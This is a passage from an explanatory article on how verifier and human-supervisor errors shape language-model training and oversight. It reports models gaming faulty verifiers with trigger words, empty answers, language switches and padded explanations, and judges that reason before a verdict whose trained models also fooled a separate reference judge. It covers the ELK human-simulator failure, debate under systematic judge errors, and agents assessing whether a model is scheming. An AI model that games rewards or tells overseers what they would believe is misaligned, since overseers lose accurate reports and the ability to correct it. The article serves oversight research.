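In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends near the accuracy it would have reached with a perfect verifier. OLMo's 80.0% fits this description only loosely, since it was still 13 points short of that accuracy after 500 steps. Systematic false negatives caused delays because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector with repetitive words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

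In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too low. When the verifier accepted answers that were close enough to correct, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every answer earned the same reward. GRPO and its variants learn only from differences in reward within a group of answers, and few of those differences remained.

The "python" models collapsed, ending with accuracy far below where they started. Even with 16 attempts per question, the "python" Qwen model found the right answer to only 4% of questions. With as many attempts, the "Certainly" model found it for 90%, about the same as the model with a perfect verifier (91%). The "Certainly" model could still do most of the sums, but training had stopped making the right answers more likely.

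These outcomes held up across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one word was worse than another

The models changed their answers to fit the rewarded word rather than just inserting it. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. For "python", they wrote a program they had no way to run and made up its output.

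Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger *t*, such as a word or phrase, it is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage an answer would have with a perfect verifier. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 1/3. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than average.

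They tested about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Rewarding "to the result" led to a plateau, because the phrase is part of a normal worked sum. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage, but it was rarer at the start, and the model stopped using it before the reward could reinforce it. Each phrase had only one run, so the pattern across phrases is more reliable than any single result.

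Whether the model finds the error matters as much as what the error rewards. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding that word did it no harm. Errors that occur only some of the time are also harder to exploit. When the verifier rewarded "python" half the time, the models ignored it and learned almost normally. When it did so 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely.

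Length was hard to exploit in these experiments. When the verifier rewarded any answer whose length fell within a set range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training. Wider ranges and ranges near the model's usual length were easier to hit. The long-answer supervisor has no upper limit on length, so its error would probably be easier to exploit than most of these ranges.

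### Why the starting error rate was a poor guide

About 80% of OLMo's answers were wrong at the start, and 12.8% of all its answers contained "reason step by". Even if all of those were wrong, the verifier's false positive rate was at most 16%, so J was at least 0.84. Yet accuracy fell to 2%. OLMo reached 87.4% with the verifier that rewarded half of all wrong answers at random, although that verifier's J was only 0.5.

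J would not have predicted a collapse later in training either. A verifier whose only errors are false positives rewards every correct answer, so its true positive rate is 1 and J can't fall below 0. Under Rad and colleagues' analysis, learning should at worst stop. But in that analysis every wrong answer is equally likely to be rewarded, whereas here the verifier always rewarded some wrong answers and never rewarded others. A model that gets most sums wrong can earn rewards more easily by using a phrase that works on every question than by doing the arithmetic.

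In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepted close answers, so that it accepted close answers that were too high but not too low, or the reverse. This verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error steadily pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

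### Beyond arithmetic

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and similarly concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. Several of the cases involve errors that nobody planted. One language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained with it became just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

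The evidence is still narrow. Gupta and Joshi took their distinction between random and systematic errors from the ETH study, so the review is not a fully independent check on it. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the main evidence against the general pattern. It reports a preregistered experiment with errors in a widely used set of programming tests. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. Zhang trained one group of small models with these tests and another with about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the two groups finished only 0.20 points apart (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), and the share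 of rewarded programs that were wrong didn't grow, even over 800 steps.

These false positives were systematic, and models could produce them. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. But each error belonged to a particular task, so no single trick worked everywhere. (Also, only about half of the apparent false positives turned out to be genuinely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests.)

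In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether this sharing matters, using a tiny network that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 questions, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They kept the number of errors fixed and changed how many questions had the same wrong answer accepted. Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5% when every question had its own accepted wrong answer, but was 16% when all 64 shared one.

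This happens because all the questions train the same weights. Training on a question where the reward accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every question, and training on one where the reward rejects it makes it less likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each question its own copy of the network.

The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below the starting level. But with a higher learning rate, the shared error grew strongly in all ten runs. Li and colleagues suggest that whether errors are shared across questions may explain why studies of larger models disagree, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, a preference for long answers is close to the worst case, because it applies to every question.

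Random errors are not always mild, either. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. The program was simple enough that they could calculate exactly which features of the request determined the decision, so they could score each explanation exactly.

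Training with this exact score raised it from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Another verifier checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly every feature, and that verifier's reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. But a verifier that randomly misread each feature 30% of the time did just as much harm, with a final score of 0.641. This was heavy noise, because each explanation involves ten features and even a 15% misreading rate affects about 80% of explanations.

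### What the reward alone can show

Someone who sees only the verifier's reward can notice when it approaches its maximum suspiciously early, or when the answers within most groups all earn the same reward. In Arunkumar and colleagues' main experiments, 51 and 68 of the 150 training steps gave the model nothing to learn from in the two runs with the verifier that ignored irrelevant features, compared with 11 and 24 with the exact verifier. With a verifier that checked only the decision, not the reasons, there were 137 such steps.

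These signs are ambiguous, because rewards also level off when a model has mastered its task. One run used a language model as part of the verifier, and its training reward also reached 1.000. Its true score was 0.865, about the same as with the exact verifier. An overseer who saw only the reward could not have distinguished this run from the ones that went wrong.

The answers themselves can provide better clues, such as a spreading phrase, a switch to another language or a growing list of reasons. In the two runs that cited too many features, the number per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the explanations became shorter, so a check on length alone would have missed the change. An overseer who spots a new habit still can't tell from the rewards whether it has replaced the skill or merely accompanies it, as "Certainly" mostly did.

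The reward can also be high whether or not an overseer has fixed the errors that matter. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier, one that removed a single wrong answer accepted on every question and one that removed an equal number of scattered errors. The reward stayed at 0.973 or above after both, but true accuracy differed by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at a higher one.

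Measuring true accuracy, the false positive rate, J and conditional advantage requires some knowledge of which answers are correct. An overseer can get a first estimate from trusted labels on a sample of the untrained model's answers. Zhang ran 16 programs per task through both sets of tests before training. The results predicted well which tasks would later produce false positives (a rank correlation of 0.80), but not how much harm those false positives would do. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. This predicted the kind of failure, but the size of the damage varied widely. For the verifier that ignored irrelevant features, the damage was 0.218 in the original setup and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeats with other software and settings.

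Because the error rate changes, the overseer also needs labels for answers written during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting a true reward alongside the training reward. Audits can also help correct a run that has gone wrong. In a language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

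Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the steps. When they used it on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then rewarded everything, so nearly all the useful signal came from the perfect one.

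Even an imperfect second verifier can sometimes reveal errors. In one task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained by reinforcement learning often listed each train's direction instead, and the original verifier accepted this. The second verifier tested the same output on a logically equivalent version of the task, where a real rule still works but a list doesn't. Training with this stricter check eliminated the shortcut.

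The second verifier helps only if it fails in different places from the first, and the model's answers may change until both fail. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict. These models learned to write answers that also fooled the separate judge the researchers used as their standard of truth.

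## What do these errors mean for people overseeing superhuman models?

Most of the weak supervisors in the experiments so far were small models or programs, and researchers could compare their labels with true ones. The supervisor of a superhuman model would be a person without an answer key. The case for expecting trouble there is a short argument:

1. Some of people's errors are systematic.
2. A very capable model can predict people's judgements well, errors included.
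3. Training rewards a model for matching those judgements, whether or not they are right.
4. So the model may learn to give the answer that a person would give, even when it has the information to give the true one.

A model that ends up this way is a human simulator. It looks honest on every question people can judge correctly, and on the rest its answers match what people would have believed anyway.

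### Two reporters with the same score

The term comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system picks the actions whose forecast looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, so it must contain the information that something is wrong.

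To extract that information, engineers could train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state. People supply the training answers, but only for simple cases where they understand what happened. Two different kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A direct translator translates the predictor's information about what happened into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. If every training answer is right, both have the same loss, and they differ only on cases too complicated for people to judge.

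Mistakes in the training answers break the tie between the direct translator and the human simulator in the simulator's favour. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions and get 20 of them confidently wrong. The direct translator contradicts those 20 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000. (The length rule in the exam is a crude human simulator that covers only one of the marker's mistakes.) A small-loss check doesn't help much, because it works only when the overseer needs it least. The 20 wrong labels have a high loss if the reporter has become a direct translator, but no loss if it has become a human simulator.

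Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if it has one plausible way to fail. They don't claim that real training would produce a human simulator, but they give reasons to take this failure seriously. If the predictor represents the world very differently from the way people do, translating its state could be more complicated than simulating a person. And a predictor that forecasts a world with people in it already contains a model of how people think. They consider it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with such a predictor would reuse that model.

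A few wrong labels might do no harm if the student starts out favouring honest answers. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples could train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be safe, but training on a billion examples might require a rate of about one in a billion. They suggest penalising an answer only when people judge it clearly worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary preferences in the labels don't count against honesty. People could also use a second model to find ways their judgements might be wrong, and decline to judge the doubtful cases.

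They also suggest tracing which training labels push the reporter towards simulating people, then re-checking or dropping those labels. This measures how a label affects the student's answers elsewhere, so it could pick out a wrong label even if it is confident and easy to predict. But it requires some cases where an honest reporter and a human simulator would give different answers, and it works best when only a few labels are to blame. In the exam, 200 of the 1,000 marks support the length rule, so re-checking a handful would change little.

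### Would a student copy people more readily than small models?

The best evidence against the argument is that larger GPT-4 students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, for a reason they call imitation saliency. Their students had trained on huge amounts of human writing, but that training wasn't designed to teach them what errors small language models make. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so imitating a human supervisor could be easy for them. When Burns and colleagues made imitation easy by putting the supervisor's verdict in the prompt, PGR fell almost to zero.

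They also warn that pretraining leakage may have made the right answers easier to bring out, because their students had probably seen many of the tasks in human-written text, at least indirectly. But a superhuman model's most valuable knowledge might never have appeared in its training text. One of their smaller tests is more encouraging, since image networks pretrained without class labels learned from AlexNet's labels and still outperformed AlexNet.

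The warning about imitation saliency is a plausible prediction, but none of the experiments described so far compares human errors with a small model's errors at the same error rate. Reward models provide some indirect evidence, because they learn from people's choices between chatbot replies.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public preference dataset. They tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people then judged each pair of answers.

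On average, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists. The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and people usually liked it too.

The cause may lie in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one reply used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn even a slight preference, like the one for jargon, into a consistent one. If two replies are otherwise equal and people choose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, a model that predicts their choices as well as possible will always score that reply higher.

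The reward models seem to have learned simple cues that go with human approval and then applied them where people don't. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's. This isn't clear evidence of a human simulator, since a good simulator would have agreed with the judges far more often, although some of the disagreement may be because the judges weren't the people who had labelled the training data. So these fairly small models support the claim that students pick up human biases, but not that they can predict human judgement well.

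*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even a small, temporary shift in raters' state can have a lasting effect. If the shift consistently favours one style of reply, it is a systematic error, and collecting more data doesn't reliably remove it. Suppose it raises the chance that raters prefer a certain reply from 50% to 53%. In the usual model of preferences, the difference between two replies' rewards is

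$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the probability that people prefer the first. The shift therefore adds 0.12 to that reply's advantage. This is small, but a chatbot trained on the reward can gain it on every prompt where the style fits.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated reply is labeled as the worse one. The models' disagreement with the human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference for the features fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. But someone has to know about a bias already to write such pairs.

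### Judges who trust the model

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgement enters every stage of training, from choosing the data to auditing the finished model, and that researchers have hardly studied its properties. The weaknesses they list include biased judgement, limited attention and difficulty checking work beyond one's expertise. These weaknesses can combine when a judge knows the model is usually right.

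In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this with 106 freelancers in the UK. Each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each option was right before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. About half the participants also got a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

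Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours of research.

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answers after their research. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so the research was somewhat informative. But people who weigh evidence without bias should, on average, lose confidence in a false answer as they learn more. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was right.

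Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 failed on these questions because the most accessible sources are misleading, and that the same sources misled the participants. Twelve questions are too few to rule this out. The research questions were also of mixed quality. For the answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer.

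In an earlier experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting freely with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while the people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw an argument for each option were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

These results seem to conflict with a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that study. On factual exam questions, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and accuracy was highest when they exchanged none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than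 the person or the model alone without anyone catching a mistake, but the advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The link between fewer messages and right answers isn't conclusive evidence for this, since harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, and it didn't appear in a second task about long stories.

All these judges were non-experts, the models are now old, and the methods were much simpler than a full debate between models. Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about more elaborate oversight methods.

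If judges do tend to believe the model, however, their errors are confident, depend on the input, and follow a rule the model can learn very easily, which is that its own first answer is right. Checking where an untrained student disagrees with the labels is one of the better ways to find wrong ones, but it would work less well here because a judge who has already read the student's answer is less likely to disagree with it.

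### When the answer key is wrong

A strong model can also expose its supervisors' errors. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and gave them to several AI agents. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong because they didn't match the experts' solutions. The experts then rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) similarly used expert audits of six physics benchmarks to separate models' errors from errors in the grading and the benchmarks.

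Chandra and colleagues tested models but didn't train them, so no model learned from the faulty solutions. If those solutions had been used as training labels, they would have penalised Astra for being right. But a student might not have learned the errors easily, because slips in separate calculations probably don't follow a common rule. The episode shows that expert labels can be wrong where a model is right, but not what a model would learn from a mistake that many experts share.

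Finding the experts' errors also depended on Astra disagreeing with them. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have matched and the problem would have counted as solved. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their own solutions, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. The experts could also resolve each disagreement by checking a calculation, but an overseer who disagrees with a model about whether a complicated plan is safe may have no comparable way to tell who is right.

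### Debate with a judge who is sometimes wrong

Debate is one way to help people judge difficult claims. Two models argue for opposite conclusions, and a person decides between them. In theoretical versions, the debaters break a hard question into smaller ones until they reach some that a person can answer directly. Asking the person repeatedly can average out random errors in the answers, but not systematic ones.

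In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who helped to invent debate, proposed a version that should tolerate a limited number of systematic errors. It assumes that

$$P_{x \sim \mu}(\text{the person is wrong about } x) \le \varepsilon$$

where μ is some distribution of questions and ε is a small number. Nobody has to know which questions the person gets wrong.

One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions covering at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. Bob can therefore imitate the most damaging pattern of human error that the assumption allows. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her statement works under every such pattern.

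Suppose ε is 1%, and Alice has two separate arguments, each enough to prove her statement. The arguments share no questions, and to spoil either one, Bob must change the answers to questions that make up 0.6% of the distribution. Spoiling both would take 1.2%, which is over the limit, so Alice wins. If she had only one argument, she would lose, even if her statement were true and the person would have answered every question correctly. The method therefore rejects some true statements in exchange for safety. For a judge like the long-answer supervisor, ε would have to be at least 20%, and few arguments would still work if Bob could change that many answers.

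Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so in Irving's proposal a frozen copy of Bob decides whether each question belongs to it. The overseer can test the copy on questions drawn from μ to check that it doesn't include too many of them in the set.

Irving acknowledges that the choice of μ is a problem. People might get only 1% of ordinary questions wrong, but trained debaters could steer a debate towards strange questions that people usually get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low one in debates.

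Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objected that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replied that a team with more expertise and more time could sometimes give better answers to compare with. He also suggested that overseers could raise ε until debates stopped producing useful results and then lower it slightly, though he admitted this wasn't a very satisfying solution.

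Neither reply fully answers the objection. Comparing a judge with a better-resourced team reveals the errors the team avoids, but not those the judge and team share. The second approach finds the largest ε at which debate is still useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher. Another objection was that the questions relevant to a specialised statement might make up only a tiny share of μ. Bob could then change the answers to all of them, so Alice could never win.

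### When AI agents do the safety research

Overseers may also rely on AI agents for much of the research into whether a new model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to estimate the probability that the next one is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't safely test for scheming by giving a new model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it proves. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement of such evidence is systematically flawed, so agents trained on those judgements will make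 systematic errors too. Training that rewards human approval would also tend to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.

Even if every study is sound, people can combine their results incorrectly. Suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten studies all find no sign of scheming. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and one that is scheming passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent, the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and a scheming model passes every study if the assumption is false. The probability that the model is scheming is then about 9%.

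Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more of these shared weaknesses than human research, because the agents share weights, training methods and data. Agents may also make mistakes that don't look like human ones, or use arguments that people can't follow. Later results eventually expose such errors in most fields, but in alignment research the first clear sign could be harm from a model already in use. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* also treats the possible lack of safe feedback as a key difficulty.

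One reader of the argument replied that people would know AI-generated research contains hidden errors and would give it less weight. The main harm would then be wasted effort, because millions of AI papers would provide only as much evidence as thousands of human ones. This is a good point, but the discount has to apply to the body of research as a whole rather than to each study separately. In the example, suppose reviewers assume that a scheming model would pass each study 80% of the time, but still treat the studies as independent. After ten clean studies, they would put the probability of scheming at about 10%, close to the correct figure. After a hundred, they would put it at about 1 in 5 billion, while the correct figure would still be about 9%. To choose the right discount, reviewers need to know how much the studies' errors overlap.

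Another reader, who works on verifying physical AI systems, argued that engineers can measure how well a set of tests covers the situations that matter. Those measurements would replace some of the difficult judgements, although the reader accepted that they wouldn't solve the problem of correlated evidence.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more optimistic about empirical alignment research, because much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives this view some support. The automated researchers in that study worked on ten alignment failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, with 28 human researchers as a comparison. But the study notes that its results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and it didn't test whether the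 improvements would last through extensive further training. Its success is compatible with Bowkis and colleagues' worry, which is mainly about questions that have no such measure.

### What an overseer can do now

Confidence, agreement and loss checks direct an overseer's attention to labels that are uncertain, disputed or hard to fit. Systematic errors can easily be among the labels that pass, so some of the auditing effort should go to a random sample of those. If a share *r* of them is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find no error is

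$$(1-r)^n$$

If 5% are wrong, 59 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, it takes 299.

These figures assume that the auditor gives the right answer. An auditor who makes the same mistakes as the original judge will find nothing, however large the sample. Auditors should therefore have more time or expertise than the judge, or at least a different background. Given the results on confirmation bias, they should probably also answer the question themselves before seeing the model's answer or the original label.

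Disagreement between a model and a trusted expert is a good reason to re-check a case, as the physics problems showed. But an overseer should also re-check some cases where they agree. Otherwise the audit will miss the errors they share.

For a powerful model like the one in their thought experiment, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters with different data and methods, and treating a plan as suspect if even one of them reports tampering. An agreement check would usually discard a single dissenting report. They expect a faulty reporter to give the answer a person would give, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention. This reasoning doesn't hold if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms.

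They also recommend collecting labels from people who are likely to make different mistakes, and labelling a small amount of data with extreme care. Where possible, they would keep some of the human data out of the predictor's training, so that it has less information about what the evaluators can detect. They think these measures might work in simpler cases, but would almost certainly fail for large models that have learned to search for ways to achieve a goal.

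Overseers can also test non-expert judges before relying on them, by giving them questions that experts have already answered, along with a model's answers, and seeing how often the judges are right. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing the result with what someone would score by accepting every answer from the model. If the judges do no better than that, their checking has not made the answers more accurate. This test can reveal mistakes that experts know how to avoid, but a mistake the experts also make would count as correct.
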